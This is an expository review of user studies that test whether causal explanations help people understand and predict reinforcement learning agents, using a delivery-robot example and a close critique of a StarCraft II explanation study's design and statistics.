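# What people understand from causal explanations of sequential decision-making agents: the user studies

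## Sequential agents and causal explanations

A sequential decision-making agent chooses a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Mobile robots, self-driving cars and programs that play strategy games are examples. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which designers attach rewards to outcomes and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. The result is often a large neural network, and people cannot find the reasons for an action simply by inspecting it. Researchers have therefore written programs that explain an agent's actions. Many of these explanations are causal, which means that they name what brought an action about or what the action was supposed to bring about. Several groups have run user studies to test whether people understand an agent better after reading them.

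A small example introduces the vocabulary. A delivery robot is carrying a parcel through an office building and comes to a junction. The parcel room is six corridor segments straight ahead, and a charger is two segments away down a side corridor. Each segment uses one unit of charge, and the battery has four units left. The robot turns into the side corridor.

The state is the information the robot's choice depends on, namely its position, its charge and the parcel on board. An action is a move it can make in that state, such as turning or going straight on. After each action the robot receives a number called a reward. Suppose the designers chose −1 for every step, +20 for a delivery and −20 for a flat battery, since someone then has to fetch the robot. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. At this junction, the policy is to turn towards the charger if the robot has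 fewer than five units of charge, and otherwise to go straight on. The threshold is five rather than six because the parcel room was only five segments away during training. The office later moved the room one segment further away, and nobody retrained the robot.

The turn makes little sense by itself, because each step has a reward of −1 on either route and the totals stay equal for three steps. On the fourth step of the straight route, the battery runs out, and that route ends with a total of −4 − 20 = −24. The detour takes eleven steps (two to the charger, one to charge, two back and six to the parcel room) and ends with a total of −11 + 20 = 9. A reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximize this total, called the return, rather than the next reward. But an observer sees only a robot carrying a parcel away from the parcel room. The reasons for the turn are the −20 on the fourth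 step of the straight route, which the robot never took, and the +20 on the eleventh step of the detour.

An image classifier does not pose this difficulty, because its answer does not affect the next image. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* that most algorithmic research on explanation has dealt with systems like classifiers, and considerably less with autonomous decision-making.

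### Causes, equations and a computed counterfactual

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, builds on this view and sorts the rival accounts of what a cause is. On the counterfactual account, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. On probabilistic accounts, a cause only has to make its effect more likely, and on transference accounts, energy has to pass from one object to another. Gyevnar and colleagues note that "causal" in everyday speech covers any reason at all, so explanations that cite a purpose, preceding conditions or what would otherwise have happened are all causal. The word has that broad sense here.

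Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl expressed the counterfactual account as a structural causal model, which a program can evaluate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines this model as a set of variables and a set of equations. External variables take their values from outside the model, while each internal variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables.

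In the robot example, the external variable U is the robot's charge when it leaves the depot, three segments before the junction. The internal variables are C, its charge at the junction; A, the route it takes; and D, which is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise.

- C = U − 3
- A = charger if C < 5, otherwise straight on
- D = 1 if A = charger or C ≥ 6, otherwise 0

With U = 7, the equations give C = 4, A = charger and D = 1. To work out what would have happened had the robot gone straight on, we replace the equation for A with "A = straight on" and leave the others unchanged. U is still 7 and C is still 4. Neither condition in the last equation holds, so D = 0 and the parcel would not have arrived. Replacing an equation in this way is an intervention, and the result is a counterfactual.

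Miller informally restates Halpern and Pearl's test for an actual cause as three conditions: the cause and the event both happened, the event would not have happened under some other value of the cause, and the cause contains nothing irrelevant. The detour passes this test as a cause of the delivery. Oddly, the low charge also passes. If the charge C had been slightly higher, at 5, the policy would have sent the robot straight on, and it would have run flat one segment short of the door. Both causal claims are true in the model, and the equations alone do not determine which one to tell a person who asks.

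### The world, the policy and the computation

The equation for D describes corridors and batteries and would hold for any robot with this battery, while the equation for A is this robot's policy. Neither describes how the robot's processor arrived at "charger". A causal model can describe the world in which the agent acts, the agent's policy, or the computation that produced the decision. The answer to "why did it turn?" can depend on which of these the model describes.

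The answer based on the world is that the parcel room was six segments away and four units of charge would not have carried the robot there. The answer based on the policy is that the charge was below five units. With exactly five units, the robot would still need the detour, but its policy would send it straight on and it would run out of charge on the way. A person who had heard only the answer about the world would wrongly predict a detour, even though that answer was true.

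Two robots can share a policy but compute their actions differently. One robot could store a table of returns learned in training and pick the action with the higher return. At four units of charge, its table lists 10 for going to the charger and −24 for going straight on, so it turns towards the charger. The other robot could use a map to simulate each route before it moves. Its map still puts the parcel room five segments away, so at four units the simulated straight route ends one segment short, and this robot turns too. The two robots act alike at this junction at every level of charge, but stored returns cause one to turn and a simulated breakdown causes the other to turn. An intervention can distinguish them. If the map is corrected, the planning robot will also turn at five units, but the same intervention can't be made on the other robot because it has no map.

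Madumal and colleagues built an action influence model, a structural causal model that attaches an action to each link and approximates the environment relative to the agent's actions. They had a good reason to model the environment. "Why not?" questions can't be answered from the policy alone, because it does not determine what would have followed from an action the agent never took. But their agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions lead to reward without learning how the environment works. The explanations therefore come from equations that the agent did not use when it acted.

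Miller makes a related distinction between explanation and justification. A justification gives the reasons why a decision was good, and need not describe the process that led to it. "Four units would not have reached the parcel room" justifies what the robot with the table did, but for the planning robot it comes close to an explanation.

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what actually determined the action. Gyevnar and colleagues object that work on explainable AI often takes fidelity as its only objective measure, even though people with different backgrounds understand the same explanation differently. The objection is fair, but explanations still need to be faithful. A listener who is given the wrong threshold will be wrong about five units, even if the explanation is clear.

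### One action or the whole policy

"Because the charge was four" explains one action, but not what the robot would do at three units or at nine. An explanation of the policy would state the rule, or enough of it to cover those cases. Researchers call explanations of single actions local and explanations of whole policies global. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain, and includes a category between these two for explanations of a particular sequence of interactions, such as the robot's whole trip with its charging stop.

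The robot's rule fits on one line, but the policy of a neural network that plays a strategy game does not, and Saulières describes several ways to make such a policy understandable. Designers can train the policy in a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree or a set of rules; the survey lists 54 works that do something like this. They can also train a readable surrogate, a second policy that imitates the opaque one. Or they can summarise the policy by showing what the agent did in selected situations. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it imitates the original accurately, and even a perfect one reproduces the policy, not the computation behind it, as the robots with the table and the map illustrate.

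Global explanations get longer as the policy gets more complex, and they cover cases nobody asked about. Local explanations are short, but the listener has to generalise from them. Someone who learns that four units was too little might infer a threshold of five, a threshold of six, or a rule that depends on the remaining distance, since all of these fit the one turn they saw. If an experimenter then asks them to predict what the robot will do in a new situation, they need the right rule, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of one action may not have given them.

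### The case from psychology

The expectation that causes would help people came from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller reviewed more than 250 social science publications and complained that most builders of explainable AI relied instead on their own intuition of a good explanation. In one of the older works in the review, the psychologist Fritz Heider argued that people seek explanations to form a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. An observer of the robot lacks such a mental model, which is a person's own picture of how the agent works.

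Experimental evidence suggests that people think about causes through counterfactuals. In a study that Miller reports, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants collisions between balls and tracked the participants' eye movements. When participants were asked what would have happened without the collision, their eyes followed the path that the ball would have taken. Statistics, by contrast, are poor explanations unless a cause accompanies them. Someone who asks why a robot turned off at a junction doesn't learn the reason from being told that it does so on three trips in ten.

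People also explain by contrast, asking why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) reports that people ask such questions when an event surprises them, and that contrastive answers are simpler and less demanding for both the person asking and the person explaining. The answers are simpler because of what the philosopher Peter Lipton calls the difference condition, by which a good answer cites only what differs between the fact and the foil. For example, a low charge explains why a robot went to the charger rather than straight on. It doesn't explain why the robot went to the charger rather than waiting at the junction for a fresh battery, since a low charge would be a reason to do either.

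An explaining program therefore has to identify the foil, which people often leave unsaid. Reading a bare "why?" as "why this rather than not this?" does not help, because Lipton showed that a full answer would then have to list every cause. But Van Bouwel and Weber, also cited in Miller's review, hold that people sometimes have no foil in mind and want only the causal history of a fact, usually out of curiosity.

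Even when the foil is settled, people expect an explanation to give only one or two of the many contributing causes. Miller concludes that extracting and displaying a causal chain is only causal attribution, and that lay users can't reasonably be expected to interpret the chain. On this view, someone still has to choose what to tell the user from a structural causal model.

Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not?" was a common question among users of context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to a user's circumstances. Madumal and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), that "why" and "why not" are the explanatory questions users most want answered. They built their system to answer those two.

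Most of this research concerns people explaining everyday events and each other's conduct. Its application to machines rests largely on de Graaf and Malle's argument, which Miller adopts, that because people give artificial agents human-like traits, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. It does not follow that such explanations will help them predict the machine correctly. Miller's review also reports that people find explanations with fewer causes more believable and more valuable, so "the battery was low" may well satisfy them whether or not they learn the right threshold. Miller allows that a designer who wants trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the true cause. Someone told that the robot always makes sure of reaching the parcel room might trust it readily until it left the junction with five units.

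## How studies measure understanding, satisfaction and trust

Satisfaction with an explanation, trust in the agent and understanding of it are separate outcomes, and researchers need a separate measure for each.

Most papers that propose a way to explain an agent don't test it on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed on explainable reinforcement learning. An older survey by Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) estimated that 0.7% of papers across explainable AI (128 of 18,254) included a human evaluation. That figure is probably too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose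 titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and counted all the others as untested. But they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the evaluations they found only asked participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no.

### Tests with a right answer

In task prediction, the participant sees the agent in some state and predicts what it will do next. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) formally defines the test as picking the action π(s) from a list, given a policy π, a state s and an explanation E. The score is the share of correct picks. Marking is easy because running the policy gives the answer, and researchers can also ask for the next several actions. Madumal and colleagues used this test with an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft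 II. The test has two drawbacks. The explanation can't mention the next action, since that would give the answer away. Agents also often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person can follow individual actions without understanding how they lead to it.

In a variant of task prediction, participants say what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. For the robot with four units of charge, one more unit is a correct answer. This variant is awkward for testing counterfactual explanations because they often contain the answer.

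In a goal identification test, participants try to identify the goal an agent was trained to pursue. Researchers train several agents in the same environment, each with its own reward function, and describe each goal in plain words. The participant sees one agent, usually with an explanation, and picks a goal from the list. The correct answer is the goal that matches the reward function used to train that agent. Huber and colleagues used a related test in which participants picked the two sources of reward that mattered most to an agent. Gyevnar and Towers also consider asking participants for the sub-goal behind the agent's next few actions. However, they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label the states by hand.

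In agent comparison, the participant chooses which of two agents suits a given task. Towers and colleagues describe a study in which Septon and colleagues ranked reward functions from the best human behaviour to irrational behaviour and trained agents on them. Participants then saw a random pair of these agents and chose the one they believed was better.

In another test, participants see the agent fail and name the cause, either in their own words or by choosing from a list. Researchers can mark the answers only if they know the true cause, and the simplest way to know it is to plant the fault themselves. For example, if the delivery robot runs out of battery one segment short of the parcel room, the right answer might be a charging threshold that suited the room's old position, rather than a weak battery. Gyevnar and Towers regard fault investigation as a main use of explanations, but they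 list no test in which participants directly name the cause of a failure.

Finally, participants can describe the agent's strategy in free text. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) suggest marking this text against an expert's account, after breaking both into concepts, relations and propositions. In their example, an expert's explanation of cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. One proposition is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. They propose calculating what percentage of the participant's items also occur in the expert's account, as a sign of how complete the participant's mental model is. However, someone who wrote a single correct sentence would score 100%. To measure completeness, a marker also needs the percentage of the expert's items that the participant mentioned.

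Free-text answers take a long time to mark, and writing them can change what participants know, because people learn by explaining things to themselves. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for such tasks.

### The satisfaction and trust scales

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their scale consists of eight statements, which participants rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). By agreeing, participants claim to understand how the system works, and judge that the explanation:

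- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust it and when not to.

To check the scale, the team asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which statements were essential, and dropped one about irrelevant details that many found confusing. The remaining items were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (this statistic approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also agree with the rest). Eight students and junior researchers then rated explanations that experts had written to be good and others that the team had deliberately made sparse, partly irrelevant and partly false. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. Eight five-point items can't add up to more than 40, so the raters may have used a longer version of the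 scale. With so few raters, the difference fell short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.08). At best, this shows that the scale can separate good explanations from clearly bad ones. The team didn't check whether people who gave high ratings had understood more.

The trust scale recommended by Hoffman and colleagues has the same format. Its eight statements are about the system itself:

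- I am confident in it and feel that it works well.
- Its outputs are very predictable.
- It is very reliable, and I can count on it to be correct all the time.
- I feel safe that I will get the right answers when I rely on it.
- It is efficient and works quickly.
- I am wary of it (agreement counts against trust).
- It performs the task better than a novice human user.
- I like using it for decision making.

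Hoffman and colleagues took most of these items from older scales and inferred the new scale's reliability from this overlap without testing it. They intended the scale for people with considerable experience of the system, and recommended using it repeatedly as trust develops. A study that shows a few short clips of an agent and asks about trust once goes against this advice. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested the validity of the more popular trust scale by Jian and colleagues, partly by checking whether a trustworthy system scores higher than an untrustworthy one. It reports the results for the Hoffman scale in a supplement.

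A higher trust score isn't necessarily better. Hoffman and colleagues want users to trust a system for the tasks it does well and to mistrust it for the others. For example, a user who strongly agrees that they can count on the delivery robot all the time is mistaken.

### Two users of one robot

Suppose a receptionist has watched many recordings of the robot at the junction, with its charge shown on screen. She has noticed that it turns when its charge is below five units and otherwise goes straight on, but she doesn't know its purpose and guesses that it patrols the building. A manager has read a description of the robot's rewards. He knows that it delivers parcels and tries to avoid a flat battery, and where the parcel room is, but he doesn't know the charging threshold.

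At five units, the receptionist correctly predicts that the robot will go straight on. The manager reasons that five units won't cover six segments and predicts a detour. He is wrong because the robot pursues its goal imperfectly. The other tests give these results:

| Measure | Receptionist | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Task prediction at five units | Passes | Fails |
| Task prediction at three or nine units | Passes | Passes |
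| Goal identification | Fails | Passes |
| Agent comparison: a delivery robot or a patrol robot, for carrying parcels | Fails | Passes |
| Agent comparison: a threshold of five or of six, for a room six segments away | Passes if she has watched both robots | Fails if he has read only their rewards |
| Cause of a flat battery after leaving with five units | Knows the threshold but not the destination | Knows the destination but not the threshold |
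| Free-text description | Gives the rule and omits the goal | Gives the goal and omits the rule |
| Satisfaction and trust scales | May score high | May score high |

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of test. Task-prediction questions about three or nine units can't distinguish these two people, and which of them does better at agent comparison depends on how the two robots differ. Their self-ratings may not differ either, since each could sincerely claim to understand the robot.

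People who do well on one test of understanding don't always do well on another. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which operators could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They also cite a study in which people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test of a person's mental model.

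### Can ratings replace tests?

Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings alone cannot show that an explanation works. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation has a purpose and an audience. It might help a developer find a fault, or help a person work alongside an agent.
2. Whether it achieves that purpose depends on what people can do after receiving it.
3. A rating records what people think of the explanation.
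4. People can think well of an explanation that has not improved what they can do.
5. Therefore a high rating does not establish that the explanation achieved its purpose, and researchers also have to measure performance.

Gyevnar and Towers say the property that matters in an explanation is actionability, which they define as the ability to affect or change human behaviour. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it would include an explanation that persuaded everyone to predict the wrong move. Most of the tests they propose avoid this problem because they count correct answers.

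People's opinions of an explanation do not always match how well they perform with it, so a questionnaire, though easier to run, is not an adequate substitute for a test. Gyevnar and Towers note that ratings may depend on who the participants are and how the questions are phrased, but this shows only that ratings are noisy. Better evidence comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs with the help of a simulated AI, which explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Participants preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more, yet they noticed the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals. The simulated AI was not a sequential agent, but Towers and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their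 own understanding did not track their accuracy at identifying an agent's goal.

The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about tests with right answers. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. These participants preferred and trusted the explanations that used similar meals, the reverse of the preference people had when deciding for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the AI and its explanation, which they may not do when making their own decision. So a good score on a prediction test doesn't guarantee that the explanation will help in use. Gyevnar and Towers's reasoning implies that the best test is the one closest to the explanation's purpose.

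Ratings are still worth collecting because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, however useful it would have been. Gyevnar and Towers accept that users' views affect whether they adopt a system. Researchers can also compare ratings with test scores to find misplaced confidence, which matters because a user with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than one who received no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations made participants trust a biased model almost ten times more than truthful ones did, so researchers who measured only trust would have rated the misleading explanations higher.

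The terms "objective" and "subjective" can cause confusion because papers define them differently. Gyevnar and Towers call a test objective if it measures what participants do, and subjective if it records their opinions. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning agents, calls every evaluation with people subjective and reserves "objective" for properties that a program can measure without human participants, such as fidelity. It warns that heavy reliance on human evaluation may reward persuasive explanations. This is a serious concern for ratings, but less so for tests that participants would fail if an explanation had persuaded them of something false.

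### Study design

A score of 70% on task prediction means little unless we know how people score without the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a control condition with no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues used two control groups in their decision experiment. One had no AI, and the other saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation, so they could separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

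A poor control can make an explanation look better than it is. Suh and colleagues found papers that compared a new method with explanations containing grammatical errors or logical flaws. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) is a subtler case. It tested summaries of how several agents coordinate, while participants in the control condition saw a separate graph of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. Participants gave better answers with the summaries, but the paper acknowledges that the graphs may mislead people about what the agents do together. Some of the difference could therefore come from the graphs confusing people, not from the summaries helping them. Adding a group that saw neither could separate these effects.

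In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, so differences between the groups partly reflect who happened to be in them. Random assignment prevents systematic bias, but the study needs many people. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions and serves as their own comparison, which takes fewer people. But participants carry over what they learn. Someone who learns from one explanation that the robot's threshold is five still knows it when they see the next. Researchers can use a different agent for each condition and vary the order of the conditions, though varying the order only balances the carry-over without removing it.

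Many studies recruit online workers, some of whom click through without reading. A comprehension check tests whether participants understood the task. Towers and colleagues removed anyone who got both introductory questions wrong. An attention check tests whether participants are still reading. Buçinca and colleagues asked common-sense questions, such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of 200 workers from their prediction experiment based on the answers. Paying bonuses for correct answers, as the study of coordinating agents did, can also help.

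Exclusions can also distort a result. If a study excludes people who fail a check on the explanation's content, and one of two explanations is much harder to follow, more people will be excluded from that group. Those who remain will be the more able or more patient ones, so the harder explanation will look better than it would have with everyone included. A check before random assignment avoids this because it can't depend on the explanation.

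Researchers also need to know what score guessing would produce. With k equally likely options it is 1/k, so 25% for four goals. A participant who guesses on four such questions has a 68% chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.75⁴), so one correct answer out of four is very weak evidence of understanding. In practice, people don't guess evenly. If the robot turns towards the charger in eight of ten test situations, someone who always answers "charger" scores 80% on a question with two options, where 1/k is only 50%. Researchers can use a control group to measure how much such habits raise scores.

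Several answers from one person are not independent. A participant who has misunderstood the agent is likely to get several questions wrong for the same reason, so 400 answers from 100 people provide less information than one answer each from 400 people. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the answers were independent.

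Suppose two groups of 100 people answer four questions each, and get 50% and 58% right. If we treat each group's 400 answers as independent, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, above the usual threshold of about two. If the correlation between one person's answers is ρ = 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9 and the gap is only about 1.65 standard errors. Towers and colleagues had 400 answers from 100 people for each type of explanation, and counted them as separate samples when they tested whether correct answers took longer than wrong ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by analysing one total score per person, or by using a statistical model that accounts for differences between people.

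## Causal chains and the prediction of an agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues used task prediction as the main test in a study with 120 participants. The study's agent played StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds a base and an army and tries to destroy the opponent's. It played a reduced version in which it could only build a supply depot (which lets a player have more units), build a barracks (which trains soldiers), train an offensive unit, or attack. The study compared causal explanations of these actions with simpler explanations and with no explanation.

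### Building an action influence model

The causal explanations came from an action influence model. People draw the model's graph, and a program then learns equations that quantify the relationships in it.

Madumal and colleagues drew the graph by hand. Its variables include the number of workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and the agent's own fighting units (Aₙ). Two more variables, enemy units destroyed (Dᵤ) and enemy buildings destroyed (D_b), stand for the rewards. An arrow between two variables means that the first influences the second when the agent takes a certain action:

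- W → S, when the agent builds a supply depot
- W → B, when it builds a barracks
- S → Aₙ and B → Aₙ, when it trains a unit
- Aₙ → Dᵤ and Aₙ → D_b, when it attacks.

The remaining three variables are the health of the agent's units, their location, and the enemy's location. They also affect how much an attack destroys.

Unlike an ordinary structural causal model, an action influence model can have several equations for the same variable, one for each action or set of actions that influences it. When the agent trains a unit, for example, the equation for Aₙ predicts it from S and B. The study used linear regression, so this equation has the form

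Aₙ = a + b·S + c·B

and the program has to find a, b and c. It did so while the agent was still learning to play. At each step it stored the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then drew random batches of these records and used each record to adjust only the equations for the action in that record. A step on which the agent built a depot therefore adjusted the equation that predicts S from W, and left the others alone.

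The arrows in the causal graph stay fixed throughout. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of causes much more easily than a program can learn a full model of the game, and that these choices can be tested against the data. But the estimated effects can be wrong even if every arrow is right. Workers and depots both accumulate during a match, so a regression could find a strong relationship between them even if extra workers did little to produce extra depots.

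Before involving people, Madumal and colleagues tested whether a program could use the equations to predict the agent's next action. The program used each equation to predict the next value of a variable, compared this with the current value, and picked the action associated with the largest difference. Its accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II and ranged from about 56% to 86% in five standard benchmark tasks. It did worst on a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions that the model can't handle.

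The StarCraft II figure is impressive, but it depends on more than the equations. Picking the largest gap assumes that the agent will do whatever changes the situation most, which is an assumption about the agent, not the game. Madumal and colleagues also don't report how often the agent took its most common action. If it attacked for most of the match, a program that always predicted "attack" would also have done well.

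### "Why?" and "why not?"

Suppose a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot. The program starts at S, the variable that the action changes, and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards, which have no outgoing arrows. This gives the chain S → Aₙ → Dᵤ, D_b, which means that more depots allow more units, which can destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

A complete answer lists every variable on the chain with its current value. In a large graph this could overwhelm the reader, so Madumal and colleagues define a shorter answer, called minimally complete. It keeps the first variable, the rewards and the variables immediately before the rewards, and drops everything in between. They keep the first variable because it is the immediate reason for the action, and the end of the chain because the psychologists McClure and Hilton found that the goal is the most important thing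 to mention when explaining an action. A reward is only a number, so the variables before it help put the goal in terms a person can understand.

No chain in the StarCraft II graph has anything to leave out, so the short answer is the same as the complete one. The rule also does not depend on what the reader already knows. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey that reproduces the graph, mentions adapting the explanations to users with different levels of knowledge as a possible extension.

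A "why not?" answer contrasts two chains. In the paper's worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program then works as follows:

1. It finds the chain for the actual action, S → Aₙ → Dᵤ, D_b, and reads off the current values.
2. It finds the chain for the alternative, B → Aₙ → Dᵤ, D_b.
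3. It computes a state in which building a barracks would have been the better choice. This state has 3 supply depots, and every other value is the same.
4. It keeps only what differs between the two states, which is S = 1 against S = 3. This applies Lipton's difference condition.
5. It adds the reward variables and puts the result into a sentence template.

The resulting explanation to the viewer is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

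It is unclear where the 3 comes from. By the paper's definition, the program simulates the variables that come after the alternative action on its chain, but S is not on the barracks chain. Elsewhere, Madumal and colleagues describe the value as the optimal or maximum number of depots at that moment. Perhaps it comes from the equation that predicts S from the number of workers, but they don't show the calculation.

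A bigger problem is that the sentence leaves out what the program has worked out, which is that one depot is too few and three would be enough. A viewer who reads the sentence and later sees the agent with two depots has to guess what it will do, like someone who hears that the delivery robot's battery was low but not that its threshold is five units.

### Four groups and eight predictions

Madumal and colleagues divided the participants evenly between four conditions, so each group had 30 people:

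- The *no explanation* group saw only video clips of the agent.
- The *relevant-variable* group also read sentences of the form "action A is likely to increase variable P", based on a template by Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), and saw a graph of states and actions.
- The *causal* group read answers from the action influence model and saw the relevant part of its graph.
- The *detailed causal* group had a version of the model that splits actions into smaller steps. Building a barracks, for example, becomes selecting a worker, selecting the type of building and selecting a position.

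The participants were online workers in the United States. On average, they rated their experience with StarCraft II at about 2 out of 5. They first learned to tell the agent's four actions apart, and anyone who then failed to identify them could not continue.

Next, participants watched five 15-second training clips. Those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had taken an action or why it hadn't taken another, as often as they liked. After each clip, participants filled in the explanation satisfaction scale.

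They then watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted the agent's next action after each one. In four of these clips, a causal chain from the training clips explained the agent's behaviour, though with different values. The other four showed novel behaviour, which participants could work out only by combining chains from different training clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. Finally, participants filled in the trust scale.

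In an earlier version of the paper, Madumal and colleagues note that participants could see the textual explanations while making their predictions. The published version doesn't mention this. If the explanations stayed on screen, participants could look up a similar case instead of remembering it, so the scores would partly reflect how well people can use an explanation in front of them, which is useful to know but different from having formed a mental model.

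### The prediction scores

The causal group scored highest. Madumal and colleagues also rescored the answers, giving no points for "I don't know". Halving the rescored means gives the average number of correct predictions out of eight, which the last column shows as a percentage.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Mean with "I don't know" worth 0 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 | 8.47 | 53% |
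| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 8.93 | 56% |
| Causal | 10.90 | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 10.10 | 63% |

The differences between the four groups were significant overall (p = 0.003). A Tukey test, which compares every pair of groups and corrects for the number of comparisons, gave these results:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal − no explanation | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
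| Causal − relevant-variable | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal − no explanation | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal − relevant-variable | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Causal − detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant-variable − no explanation | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

The paper's text swaps the first two p-values, giving 0.006 for the comparison with relevant-variable explanations and 0.034 for the comparison with no explanation. The table, which has them as above, must be right. All the groups are the same size and the test uses one variance estimate for all of them, so the larger difference must have the smaller p-value.

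A gain of 2.4 points equals 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. People who saw only the clips got 53% right, so the causal explanations closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. This is a substantial effect for a few short explanations. People given the explanations still predicted the agent much less accurately than the program that used the equations, although that program wasn't tested on the same eight questions.

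Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would score 8, only half a point below the no-explanation group's average, so the comparison could have been distorted if one group had been more cautious than another. However, the rescored means are so close to the originals that participants must have chosen that answer fewer than ten times in 960 predictions, too few to distort the comparison. Both significant differences remained significant after rescoring (p = 0.005 against no explanation and p = 0.035 against relevant-variable explanations).

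Participants may have avoided answering "I don't know" because of how they were paid. In the earlier version of the paper, Madumal and colleagues mention a bonus of 50 cents for every point above 13. Anyone who answered "I don't know" three times could score at most 13, so participants who knew about the bonus had a reason to guess.

The average score from guessing depends on how many actions participants chose between. According to the published paper, participants had three options, and the option they selected "includes 'I don't know'". This could mean two actions and "I don't know", or three actions with "I don't know" as an extra. Someone who guessed an action every time would score 8 × 2 × ½ = 8 on average with two actions, and 8 × 2 × ⅓ ≈ 5.3 with three.

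The ambiguity doesn't affect the differences between groups, but it changes how to interpret the score of the people who saw only clips. If there were two actions, they did about as well as chance (53% against 50%), so watching the agent taught them almost nothing useful. If there were three, they did much better than chance (53% against 33%), and the explanations added to what people could already learn from watching. The wording in the earlier version of the paper fits three actions better. The chance level is clearer for a question in *CausalXRL* (2026), a more recent study of behaviour prediction in another strategy game. The question lists six possible plans for the agent, so a guesser has a one-in-six chance of being right.

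The detailed causal explanations did not significantly beat either baseline. However, the two causal groups differed by only 0.73 points, which is well within chance, so we can't conclude that too much detail cancels the benefit of causal explanations.

The study was too small to settle the matter. The intervals in the table imply that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, roughly the spread that luck alone would produce in eight independent answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. With this much noise and 30 people per group, two groups had to differ by nearly 1.9 points to reach significance. The two causal groups combined scored 1.8 points higher than the two baselines combined, a gap of about three and a half standard errors. Madumal and colleagues didn't plan or report this comparison, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that the detailed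 version also helped.

Participants did slightly worse on the four novel clips than on the familiar ones. Madumal and colleagues plot the two sets of scores separately but don't test whether the causal group's advantage holds for the novel clips alone. That test would have been valuable because people can answer questions about familiar behaviour by matching the new clip to an old one. To predict novel behaviour, they have to combine causal chains, which someone with a causal mental model should be able to do.

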